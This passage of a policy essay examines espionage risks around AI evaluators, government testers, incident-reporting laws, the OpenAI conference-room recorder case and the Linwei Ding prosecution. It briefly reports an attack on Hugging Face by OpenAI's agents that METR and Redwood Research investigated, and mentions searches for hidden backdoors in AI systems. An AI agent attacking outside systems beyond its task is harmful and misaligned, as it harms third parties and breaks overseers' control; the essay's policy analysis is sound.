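The norm also allows a state to put its computer emergency response team inside an intelligence agency. Britain did this in 2016, when it merged its national team into the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Companies that ask the centre for help rely on GCHQ to keep that work separate from its intelligence collection, and they can't check whether it does.

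### What AI evaluators promise

AI evaluators have no licensing body that could bar a member for passing secrets to a spy. Australia's regulator of tax advisers, by contrast, barred a PwC partner for two years for misusing government plans. Evaluators are bound mostly by contracts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes one that bars a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

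AI evaluators have begun to write their own standards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adapts practices from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. In a letter, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The evaluators behind the letter also don't want embedded evaluators to have other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

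These standards are mainly meant to keep evaluators independent of developers, not of governments. Anthropic and OpenAI worry more about leaks, but mainly to competitors. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from being embedded at two developers at once. Neither measure would stop an evaluator from talking to an intelligence officer afterwards.

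Developers can end an evaluator's access for leaking, but they could also end it for embarrassing them. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". After investigating the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting in outsiders had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access have good reason to keep its secrets, but they are also less free to report its failings.

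### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Both companies have since started, on terms that give the evaluators different amounts of freedom:

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
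| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company computers, office space and internal systems | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training data | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

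Reuters reported the Anthropic terms in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

METR's team at Anthropic cannot see customer data or the design of the models, which denies a spy some useful information, including material for blackmail. But the team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, so it probably learns early what unreleased models can do. METR also has an agreement to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. An intelligence service that recruited the right person at METR might learn about both companies.

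According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers have given it access to their models. By contrast, Anthropic directly pays Accenture, whose AI business Faculty was Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. These ties may make Accenture less willing to criticise Anthropic, but they also give it much more to lose if it betrays Anthropic's secrets. Accenture also works for American defence and intelligence agencies. Nobody has accused it of passing anything to them, but an evaluators' code concerned with espionage would require firms to disclose such work.

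Employees also need to be able to talk privately to evaluators, because these conversations can reveal dangers that a company would prefer to hide. Developers find this hard to permit safely, because secrets can easily leak the same way. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

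OpenAI's agreement with Apollo deals with part of this problem. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These terms restrict what Apollo publishes, so similar terms would not stop a spy from passing on information privately.

### Testers who work for a government

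Government testers, such as those at Britain's AISI, work for a state, whereas OPCW inspectors may not tell any state what they learn. Britain's Civil Service Code forbids officials from disclosing official information without authority. This bars testers from gossiping about what they find but does not prevent an authorised report to GCHQ.

Section 19 of Britain's Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give the intelligence services information to help them do their work, and doing so does not breach a duty of confidence. The section applies to private evaluators as well as officials. It doesn't require disclosure, so a tester who wants to keep a developer's secrets can still refuse. Because the law leaves that choice to the tester, a professional norm could matter a great deal.

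Both AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have had ties to intelligence agencies from early on. The head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became AISI. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor set up a group on AI and national security that included the NSA. As Hurel and colleagues describe, CAISI now also looks for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, which is close to intelligence analysis. These ties are public and are not evidence that anyone has misused a developer's results. They also help testers, because intelligence agencies know a lot about the attacks that testers look for.

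Testers at these institutes meet some of the conditions for refusing. Many are researchers who could work for a university or a developer, and they care what other researchers think of them. But the career of an officer on loan from an intelligence agency would depend on that agency, as Moore's did. An institute that wanted developers' trust could follow Blix's example by employing its testers directly and accepting intelligence without giving any back. It would then be less useful to the government, which pays for it partly to learn about threats to national security.

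### Former intelligence officers at developers

Frontier developers have hired former intelligence officers to protect themselves from foreign spies. These recruits have a lasting duty to keep their old agency's secrets and, like other employees, a contractual duty to keep the developer's. They may also have friends at the agency and may think it patriotic to help the agency.

Former intelligence officers can remain loyal to their own country's citizens while working for another government. Former NSA staff helped the United Arab Emirates hack the phones and computers of activists and foreign governments in an operation called Project Raven. One of them, Lori Stroud, told Reuters in 2019 that she had accepted much of this work but turned against it when she found that Americans were among the targets. Three other former American operatives paid $1.68 million in 2021 to settle charges over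 similar work for the Emirates.

A former American intelligence officer working at OpenAI or Anthropic would probably resist an approach from Chinese intelligence. She might be much less suspicious of a request from her old agency, even if the company had not agreed to it. The norms of her former profession therefore protect an American developer better against foreign states than against its own government. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring staff to report every approach from an intelligence service, including a friendly one.

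### Could states put evaluators off limits?

A pledge modelled on the CIA's would bar intelligence officers from posing as AI evaluators and bar their services from recruiting evaluators or asking them to collect information. It could still allow a government institute to share results if the developer had agreed. Evidence that a service was paying an evaluator would be enough to prove a breach, regardless of what information the service sought.

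A pledge not to use AI evaluators for spying would require states to give up more than the CIA did in 2014, when it made a similar pledge about vaccination campaigns. Evaluators routinely see unreleased models, while vaccinators rarely get near an intelligence target. The harm from a breach would also be less visible than a fall in vaccination, since developers might quietly stop admitting evaluators and the public would learn less about dangerous models. Britain has the best reason to make such a pledge, because AISI tests American models largely by invitation. China has little comparable access to lose, so a Chinese pledge would deserve less trust. The Iraq case is also discouraging, because American officials used weapons inspections for spying even though they knew this might discredit the inspections.

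Evaluators could act without waiting for governments. They could refuse to employ anyone who still works for an intelligence service, state explicitly that their confidentiality rules apply to governments, and promise to tell the developer if an intelligence service approaches them. A ban on former officers, like the Peace Corps' ban on former CIA staff, would make hiring harder, because many of the people best able to test a model's hacking skills learned their trade in intelligence.

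## Official reporting of espionage

A state loses trust over an operation only if someone reveals it. In an earlier example, a state passed up a secret worth 100 because it faced a 15% chance of public blame and would lose 800 if blamed, an expected loss of 120. The example assumed that whoever identified the state would name it publicly. If they named it only half the time, the expected loss would fall to 60 and the state would go ahead.

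A company that discovers spying can report it to a government, a government can warn a company or tell the public, and an insider can report to someone with the power to investigate. Legislators wrote most of the rules for these reports with accidents, customers or investors in mind, so the rules are poorly suited to espionage.

### What companies must report

No general American law requires a company to tell the government that someone has stolen its trade secrets. Google chose to report its engineer Linwei Ding, and said it had "quickly referred the case to law enforcement", according to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. Prosecutors dated his first uploads to May 2022, and the public learned of them in March 2024.

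Companies cleared to handle American classified information must report suspected espionage to the FBI and suspicious contacts to the Pentagon's security agency. These rules protect government secrets and usually don't cover an AI developer's commercial research.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign state could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without the developer having to report it. If that state later used the copy to kill or injure someone, the developer would have to report the theft, but too late for the report to be much use as a warning.

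New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered theft of model weights if the theft showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the definitions close to California's, so theft that injures nobody probably falls outside the New York law too.

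The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. They must describe the chain of events and its causes, but the code does not separately require them to say who was responsible. An American developer that complies will also give a foreign authority useful intelligence about where its defences failed.

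Investors may learn of a cybersecurity incident before the public authorities do. Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, companies with publicly traded shares must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The attorney general can delay disclosure for 30 days if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety, then for another 30, and in extraordinary national-security cases for 60 more.

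F5, an American maker of networking equipment, used this delay in 2025. It learned on 9 August that hackers had been in its systems, and told investors on 15 October. The hackers had taken source code and information about undisclosed vulnerabilities, which is similar to the material AI developers now hold. F5 said the hackers worked for a state but did not say which one, and the rule did not require it to.

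| Rule | Who is told | Deadline | Weights stolen, nobody hurt | Confidential meetings bugged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency office | 15 days | No duty | No duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | State financial regulator | 72 hours | Probably no duty | No duty |
| EU code of practice | EU AI Office | 5 days | Must report | Only if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
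| SEC rule | Investors | 4 business days | Must disclose if material | Only if material and carried out through company systems |

None of the four makes a foreign state's involvement a reason to report. A company that suspects state spying but finds no theft or break-in may not have to report it to anyone. European privacy law, by contrast, gives companies 72 hours to notify a regulator of most breaches of personal data, so a company may have to report a stolen customer list sooner than stolen model weights.

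Governments may also keep the reports they receive confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymous summaries, and the AI Office must protect companies' confidential information. These reports could help officials improve security, but they damage a spying state's reputation only if someone makes the accusation public.

### What governments tell companies

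American intelligence agencies have a duty to warn people of threats of killing, serious injury or kidnapping, but not of theft. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required agencies to set up ways to share technical information about threats with companies, but left the agencies wide discretion over what to share. The FBI's policy is to notify victims of computer break-ins, though agents may wait if a notice would damage an investigation.

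When officials warn someone whom foreign spies are cultivating, they usually do so in a defensive briefing, but nobody has a right to one. Swan, Haberman and colleagues report in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* that American intelligence had concluded that Alice Huang, the executive close to Nvidia's chief, was passing information to Beijing. Their unnamed sources said President Trump had been briefed about a year before the report appeared in October 2026 and had chosen not to act. Jensen Huang had received no warning. Trump has said he doesn't remember receiving the information, and China denies the allegations.

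Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target* notes that officials may have kept quiet to avoid alerting Alice Huang. A warning to Jensen Huang might have reached her while the surveillance was still going on. But their silence also left him to go on meeting her without knowing that officials suspected her of spying. Swan and colleagues suggest a less defensible reason, that Trump was wary of disrupting Nvidia's chip sales and trade relations with China.

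Nvidia's spokesman told Swan and colleagues that the company was "confident" officials would tell it about anyone who threatened American industry. A spokesman later confirmed that officials had never warned Nvidia's chief executive, according to Hindustan Times' *How Jensen Huang's Affair Spiraled Into a National Security Nightmare*. Companies that rely on the government for warnings may therefore be wrong to treat the lack of one as evidence that they are safe.

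Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some executives find the help "often one-sided". If they mean that companies share more information than they receive, agencies have an understandable reason, since passing intelligence to a company can expose its source. But a company that gets nothing in return has less reason to voluntarily report the next suspicious incident, and agencies depend on companies for most of what they know about activity inside company offices and servers.

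### What governments tell the public

Two American laws require regular reports to Congress on economic espionage. A 1994 law requires updates every two years on foreign spying against American industry. The public 2011 report called Chinese actors the world's "most active and persistent perpetrators" of economic espionage and also named Russia. Under a law signed in January 2023, the president must send Congress an annual list, for seven years, of foreign people and organisations involved in major thefts of American trade secrets. The list may have a classified annex.

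Such reports show which countries the government worries about, but rarely give enough evidence to judge a particular theft. For that, the public depends on official attribution of individual operations.

Investigators start with technical traces, such as reused code, rented servers and the hours when the hackers work. These can connect several break-ins to one group, but not necessarily to a government. Intercepted messages or an informant may show which government is behind the group, and intelligence agencies usually keep that evidence secret. Ministers then decide whether to name the state, weighing diplomacy as well as proof.

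Technical traces can also mislead. Hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted code resembling that of a North Korean group. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack, but Russia denied involvement.

Governments with similar information may also differ in whom they publicly blame. In July 2021, the United States and its allies condemned the hacking of Microsoft's Exchange email software. The United States and the United Kingdom blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, while the European Union said only that the activity came from Chinese territory. China denied responsibility.

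The UN experts who agreed in 2015 to protect computer emergency teams also agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated". They did not say how much evidence is needed, and several Western governments maintain that international law does not oblige them to publish any. Audiences that already trust the accuser may accept an accusation without evidence, but others have little basis for judging it, and theirs may be the trust the spying state most fears losing.

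### What insiders can report

Employees may know about an operation that their company or government would prefer to keep quiet. SB 53 protects developers' staff who assess or manage safety incidents if they report to their managers, California's attorney general or federal authorities. They must also reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A security engineer who knows that the company has concealed a theft of weights might struggle to show either. Another California law protects employees who report a suspected breach of any law, but concealing the theft may be legal.

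A 2016 federal law also lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report a suspected crime. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so it would not have covered a conversation with METR.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said on a podcast that he had sent board members a memo saying the company's security was too weak against foreign spies. He said OpenAI formally warned him over the memo and later cited it when firing him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

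The insider may also be an intelligence officer. An American officer who objects to using a safety tester as an informant can complain to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and can send it to Congress. But the complaint must concern a serious abuse or a breach of law, and deceiving a foreign developer may be neither under American rules. Even a successful complaint would normally stay classified, so it might stop an operation without anyone outside the government learning of it.

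### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company suspected Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked there since July 2025. He denies the charge.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 28 September | Someone installs the recorder, according to OpenAI |
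| 30 September | OpenAI staff find it |
| 5 October | A newly installed camera films Alfozan checking behind the television, the FBI says |
| 9 October | Federal agents arrest him |
| 13 October | A court unseals the complaint, and OpenAI confirms that it was the target |
| 27 October | An indictment charges him with intercepting oral communications |
| 6 November | He pleads not guilty |
| 24 November | A magistrate judge orders his release on a $1 million bond |
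| 25 November | Prosecutors ask the court to revoke his release |

OpenAI said nothing publicly for 13 days, and some of that delay was useful because an immediate announcement would have warned whoever had planted the recorder. The room had no camera when the recorder was planted, according to KSAT, and the company added one after the discovery. OpenAI also reported the device to the FBI, although none of the four rules clearly required it to, since the weights were apparently untouched, nobody was hurt and the company's shares were not publicly traded.

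The complaint contains much circumstantial evidence. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that cameras elsewhere in the office had placed Alfozan near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to attend meetings there. He had searched internally for executives' calendars and meeting rooms, and someone had used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt storage cards, according to The Tribune. Security staff also found a second, similar recorder in a bag with his identification.

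Officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats". But the only charge is interception, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and the complaint does not explain why Alfozan wanted the recordings.

In November, prosecutors revealed more while arguing that Alfozan might flee. They said his laptop held more than 160 hours of audio, including dozens of OpenAI meetings and at least one with a foreign government's representatives, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times. The article attributes all 160 hours to the device behind the television. If the device was installed only two days before staff found it, it could not have recorded that much, so there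 must have been other recorders or earlier visits. Prosecutors also said that Alfozan had sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and uploaded some to Dropbox, in a filing described in Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026).

The same filing alleges he was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government while he was recording. Earlier filings say he asked an OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. He was also in contact with the minister, who attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in September. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* also reports alleged contact with the Saudi royal family.

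These contacts look suspicious given the recordings, but they could be innocent. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and well known in Saudi technology circles, so he might have met officials and taken an interest in the company's dealings with them anyway. His lawyers say he has no covert ties to the government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. The recorder used a hobbyist's circuit board, although OpenAI called it "sophisticated".

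The travel arrangements are similarly ambiguous. Prosecutors say that the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for his wife and son, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked them after the flight was cancelled. The defence responds that the soldier is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*.

Shortly before the November hearing, prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or another government's agent. At the hearing, one prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. This is consistent with the concession, since possessing such material does not prove that he stole it to benefit another government. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said, according to The Times of Israel's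 *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors seeking to revoke his release cited his ties to Saudi Arabia as a reason he might leave.

Nobody has publicly identified a foreign government that received the recordings, or shown that one asked for them. American prosecutors have been willing to name Saudi Arabia before. In 2019 the Department of Justice alleged that two former Twitter employees had obtained information about the kingdom's critics under the "direction and control of Saudi officials". Prosecutors have not brought such a charge against Alfozan. This doesn't clear the Saudi government, because the investigation continues, but other countries have no sound basis for blaming it.

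### Reasons to stay quiet

OpenAI was less open about a 2023 breach of its internal communication channels. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told employees and the board about it, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the attacker had taken no customer or partner information and was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. Nobody outside the company could check whether they were right about the attacker.

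The 2011 report to Congress found that companies often hide thefts for fear of losing the confidence of investors, customers and employees. Nvidia's fall in value gives developers a recent reason for that fear, though espionage caused only part of the fall. Nvidia's board announced an inquiry into whether foreign spies had targeted Jensen Huang only after newspapers reported the story. A company that admits to a theft may also invite lawsuits, put off customers who entrusted it with their secrets and show the thief which methods it can detect.

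A developer that hid a serious theft while selling shares could be investigated for misleading investors. California's attorney general is examining whether Nvidia misled investors about chip sales to China, according to The Straits Times' *US probing alleged Chinese spy tied to former Nvidia CEO*. That investigation concerns exports rather than theft.

Governments have better reasons for secrecy, but they can also use those reasons as excuses. An accusation can cause an agency to lose an informant or a useful wiretap, and a minister who wants a trade deal can cite that risk to stay silent. Because the evidence is classified, outsiders can't tell whether officials are protecting a source or avoiding a quarrel. A time limit on secrecy would help. The SEC rule already works roughly this way, because an official has to justify each extension and the delay eventually runs out.

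### How far to trust developers' threat reports

Developers have started to fill the gap with their own reports. Anthropic and OpenAI now publicly accuse named states, hacking groups and competing companies of abusing their models. The two developers have evidence that few others can see, including account records, payment details and users' requests. They can also publish within weeks, while a criminal case may take years.

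AI developers have much stronger evidence of what an account did than of who ordered it. They can see from their logs that thousands of accounts asked similar questions through the same proxy service, but they can seldom tell whether a student, a company or a ministry was paying. Anthropic's distillation claims against Chinese labs, for example, would not establish that the Chinese government was involved even if every figure were correct.

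In November 2025 Anthropic reported "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. China rejected the claim. Security researchers complained that the report lacked technical details, such as server addresses, that other defenders would need to look for the same group. Anthropic also corrected the attack's reported speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The mistake doesn't undermine the main finding, but an outside reviewer with access to the logs would probably have caught it.

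Developers also gain from some of their accusations. A report that Chinese competitors copy American models supports the case for export controls and attributes the competitors' progress to copying. This self-interest is a reason to treat the report cautiously, but not to assume it is false. Admissions that embarrass the developer deserve more trust, as do statements in share prospectuses, because investors can sue if they are false.

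Agreement between accusers strengthens a case only if they have separate evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a lab is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that a developer is four times as likely to accuse a guilty lab as an innocent one. One accusation raises the probability of guilt to 80%. A second accuser, equally reliable and with its own evidence, raises it to 94%. If the second accuser relies only on the first one's logs, the probability should stay near 80%. American security agencies made similar charges about distillation in September, but the public cannot tell how far they relied on the developers' data.

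A developer could let an outside body inspect the raw logs under a confidentiality agreement and have that body publish its own view of the attribution, including any doubts. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI already have much of the necessary trust and access, though checking who is behind an account takes different skills from testing a model. Until a developer does this, a threat report is good evidence that the developer saw abuse on its own systems and a reasonable lead on who was responsible, but weak grounds for punishing a state.

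## Enforcement against spies and the states behind them

A government that wants to punish spying on an AI company can go after the person who took the secrets, the company that used them or the state behind the theft. The evidence it needs and the damage it can do depend on the target. The main American options are:

| Target | Tool | What the punishing side must show | What the target loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
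| Individual | Prosecution | Every element of a crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Liberty and money, or only the freedom to travel if abroad |
| Individual | Expulsion of a diplomat | Nothing | The posting |
| Company | Export blacklist | Reasonable cause to think it a security risk | American goods, software and technology |
| Company | Trade-secret sanctions | That it knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft | Possibly its US assets and banking |
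| Company | Pentagon list | That it is a Chinese military company | Defence contracts |
| Company | Lawsuit by the victim | That theft is more likely than not | Damages, if the victim can collect them |
| State | Tariffs | An unfair practice that burdens American trade | Export sales |
| State | Countermeasures | That the state broke international law | Something the victim owed it |
| State | Withdrawal of access | Enough to convince whoever granted it | Tests, visits or contracts |

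Expelling a diplomat is easy because the host government does not have to give a reason. But expulsion works only against officers under diplomatic cover, and their service can send replacements. An engineer who spies inside an AI company has no such cover, so the government has to prosecute.

Officials can usually punish a company without going to court. To put it on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, they need only "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens American security or foreign policy, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) explains. American suppliers then need a licence to sell to it, which the government will probably refuse.

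The victim can also sue. In 2020 an American jury awarded the radio maker Motorola Solutions about $765 million against Hytera, a Chinese competitor that had hired Motorola engineers who brought confidential files with them. Courts later reduced the award. Hytera had sales in the United States to lose, but a company with no business outside China could mostly ignore such a judgment.

States are the hardest to punish. In 2018 the Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly in response to the hacking of American companies. In the trade deal that followed in 2020, China promised stronger legal protection for trade secrets, but the deal did not address hacking by Chinese intelligence services. Countermeasures are even harder to justify, because copying a model's weights may not break international law.

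### The Economic Espionage Act

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences. Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) means taking a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, while intending or knowing that this will harm the owner. Economic espionage (section 1831) means taking a secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, its agent or an organisation it controls. Prosecutors must prove that intent or knowledge in an espionage case, but they don't have to show that the thief intended to harm the owner.

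The foreign government need not have taken part in the theft. Vince Chhabria, the federal judge in the case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding, confirmed this in April 2025 and also ruled that the thief need not have disclosed the secrets to anyone, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The benefit to the foreign government can be strategic, tactical or reputational, whereas section 1832 requires an economic benefit.

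However, the benefit must go to the government, not just to the country. An engineer who uses stolen secrets to start a company in China may strengthen the Chinese economy while intending only to get rich. Chhabria warned prosecutors before the trial that this distinction could be a problem for them.

Prosecutors had proved a benefit to the state in an earlier case against Hao Zhang, who stole designs for a wireless component from his American employer. The U.S. Department of Justice said he and a partner had moved to China under a plan laid out by officials at state-controlled Tianjin University. Zhang used the stolen secrets in a lab he founded there. A judge convicted him of economic espionage in 2020 and sentenced him to 18 months.

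### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account and continued for about a year. Prosecutors alleged that he avoided detection by pasting the files' contents into a note-taking app on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the engineer took more than 2,000 pages describing Google's AI chips, a custom networking card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The pages covered the systems that train and run Google's models, not the models' weights.

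By June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. He spent that winter in China and helped Rongshu raise money. In 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from that November about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors say an intern used Ding's Google badge while Ding was in China, to make it look as though he was in the office.

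In late 2023, Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China match international standards in computing infrastructure. That December he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024 with four counts of theft. A new indictment in February 2025 charged seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. After an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The maximum terms, 15 years for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count, totaled 175 years.

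In August, Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions, acquitting him of all seven counts. Ding had uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in Chinese government bodies came mostly from later in 2023. Chhabria thought it "too great a leap" to infer his earlier intent from his later contacts, Courthouse News reported. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

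On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding for the seven thefts to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range under American sentencing guidelines, which depend heavily on financial loss, was zero to six months. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no financial loss and asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria considered even the top of the range too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

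Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000. His fine was $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, but $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, so the result may change.

The alleged link to China did not lengthen his final sentence. In 2020 another former Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, was sentenced to 18 months for taking a trade secret about self-driving cars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. No foreign state was involved, and he had pleaded guilty to a single count. President Trump pardoned him before he served any of the sentence.

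The acquittal also exposes a difficulty that may arise in other AI cases, because a theft for a foreign state can look the same at the time as a theft by someone who only later looks for a buyer. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, note that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof of intent. Prosecutors may be able to avoid the problem by charging a thief's later conduct, since the Act also forbids passing on stolen secrets or knowingly keeping them for a foreign government's benefit, but they would still have to prove that intent.

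### Punishing a company with less proof

In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, even though the judge had found no proof that Ding meant to help the Chinese government when he took the files. It acted under the January 2023 law that also requires an annual list of major trade-secret thieves. The department found that Zhisuan "has knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft" of American trade secrets, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). That test doesn't require a link to a foreign state, so the department could impose sanctions despite the acquittal.

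The department also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a prominent Chinese investor in start-ups, and three of its affiliates, saying that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan early funding in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing and said it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). No court has tested either claim. Because sanctions don't have to wait for a court, they are faster than prosecution and more likely to hit an innocent company. If MiraclePlus did invest, the penalty gives other investors a reason to ask where a founder got his technology, but if it didn't, they learn only that dealing with Chinese start-ups is risky.

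Washington had first used the law in February, against Operation Zero, a Russian broker. An Australian employee of an American defence contractor had stolen eight tools for exploiting undisclosed software flaws, according to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Operation Zero openly advertised such tools to customers including the Russian government. This trade resembles one of the biggest threats to AI developers. A thief who took a developer's list of undisclosed flaws might look for a similar buyer, and the government could sanction that buyer without proving which state ended up with the list.

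### The response to distillation

Chinese companies have been threatened many times over distillation, but apparently none has been penalized specifically for it. One reason is that it is unclear which American law distillation breaks. Lohn told Congress's China commission that it might not violate the main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, or amount to economic espionage. Developers sell their models' answers to any customer, so it is hard to argue that the answers are secrets.

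The anti-hacking law may be more useful than trade-secret law. Just Security suggests it because the labs allegedly opened accounts with false identities to get around restrictions, but notes that American prosecutors could rarely arrest the people responsible in China. In April 2026 senators introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Lohn doubted that the bill had enough "teeth" to live up to its title, though he thought making the practice explicitly illegal might help.

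The White House also accused China that month of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the complaint with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no commitments, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

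Later in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. American security agencies made their own accusations in September. Yet as of early December, the government does not appear to have sanctioned or blacklisted any company for distillation itself.

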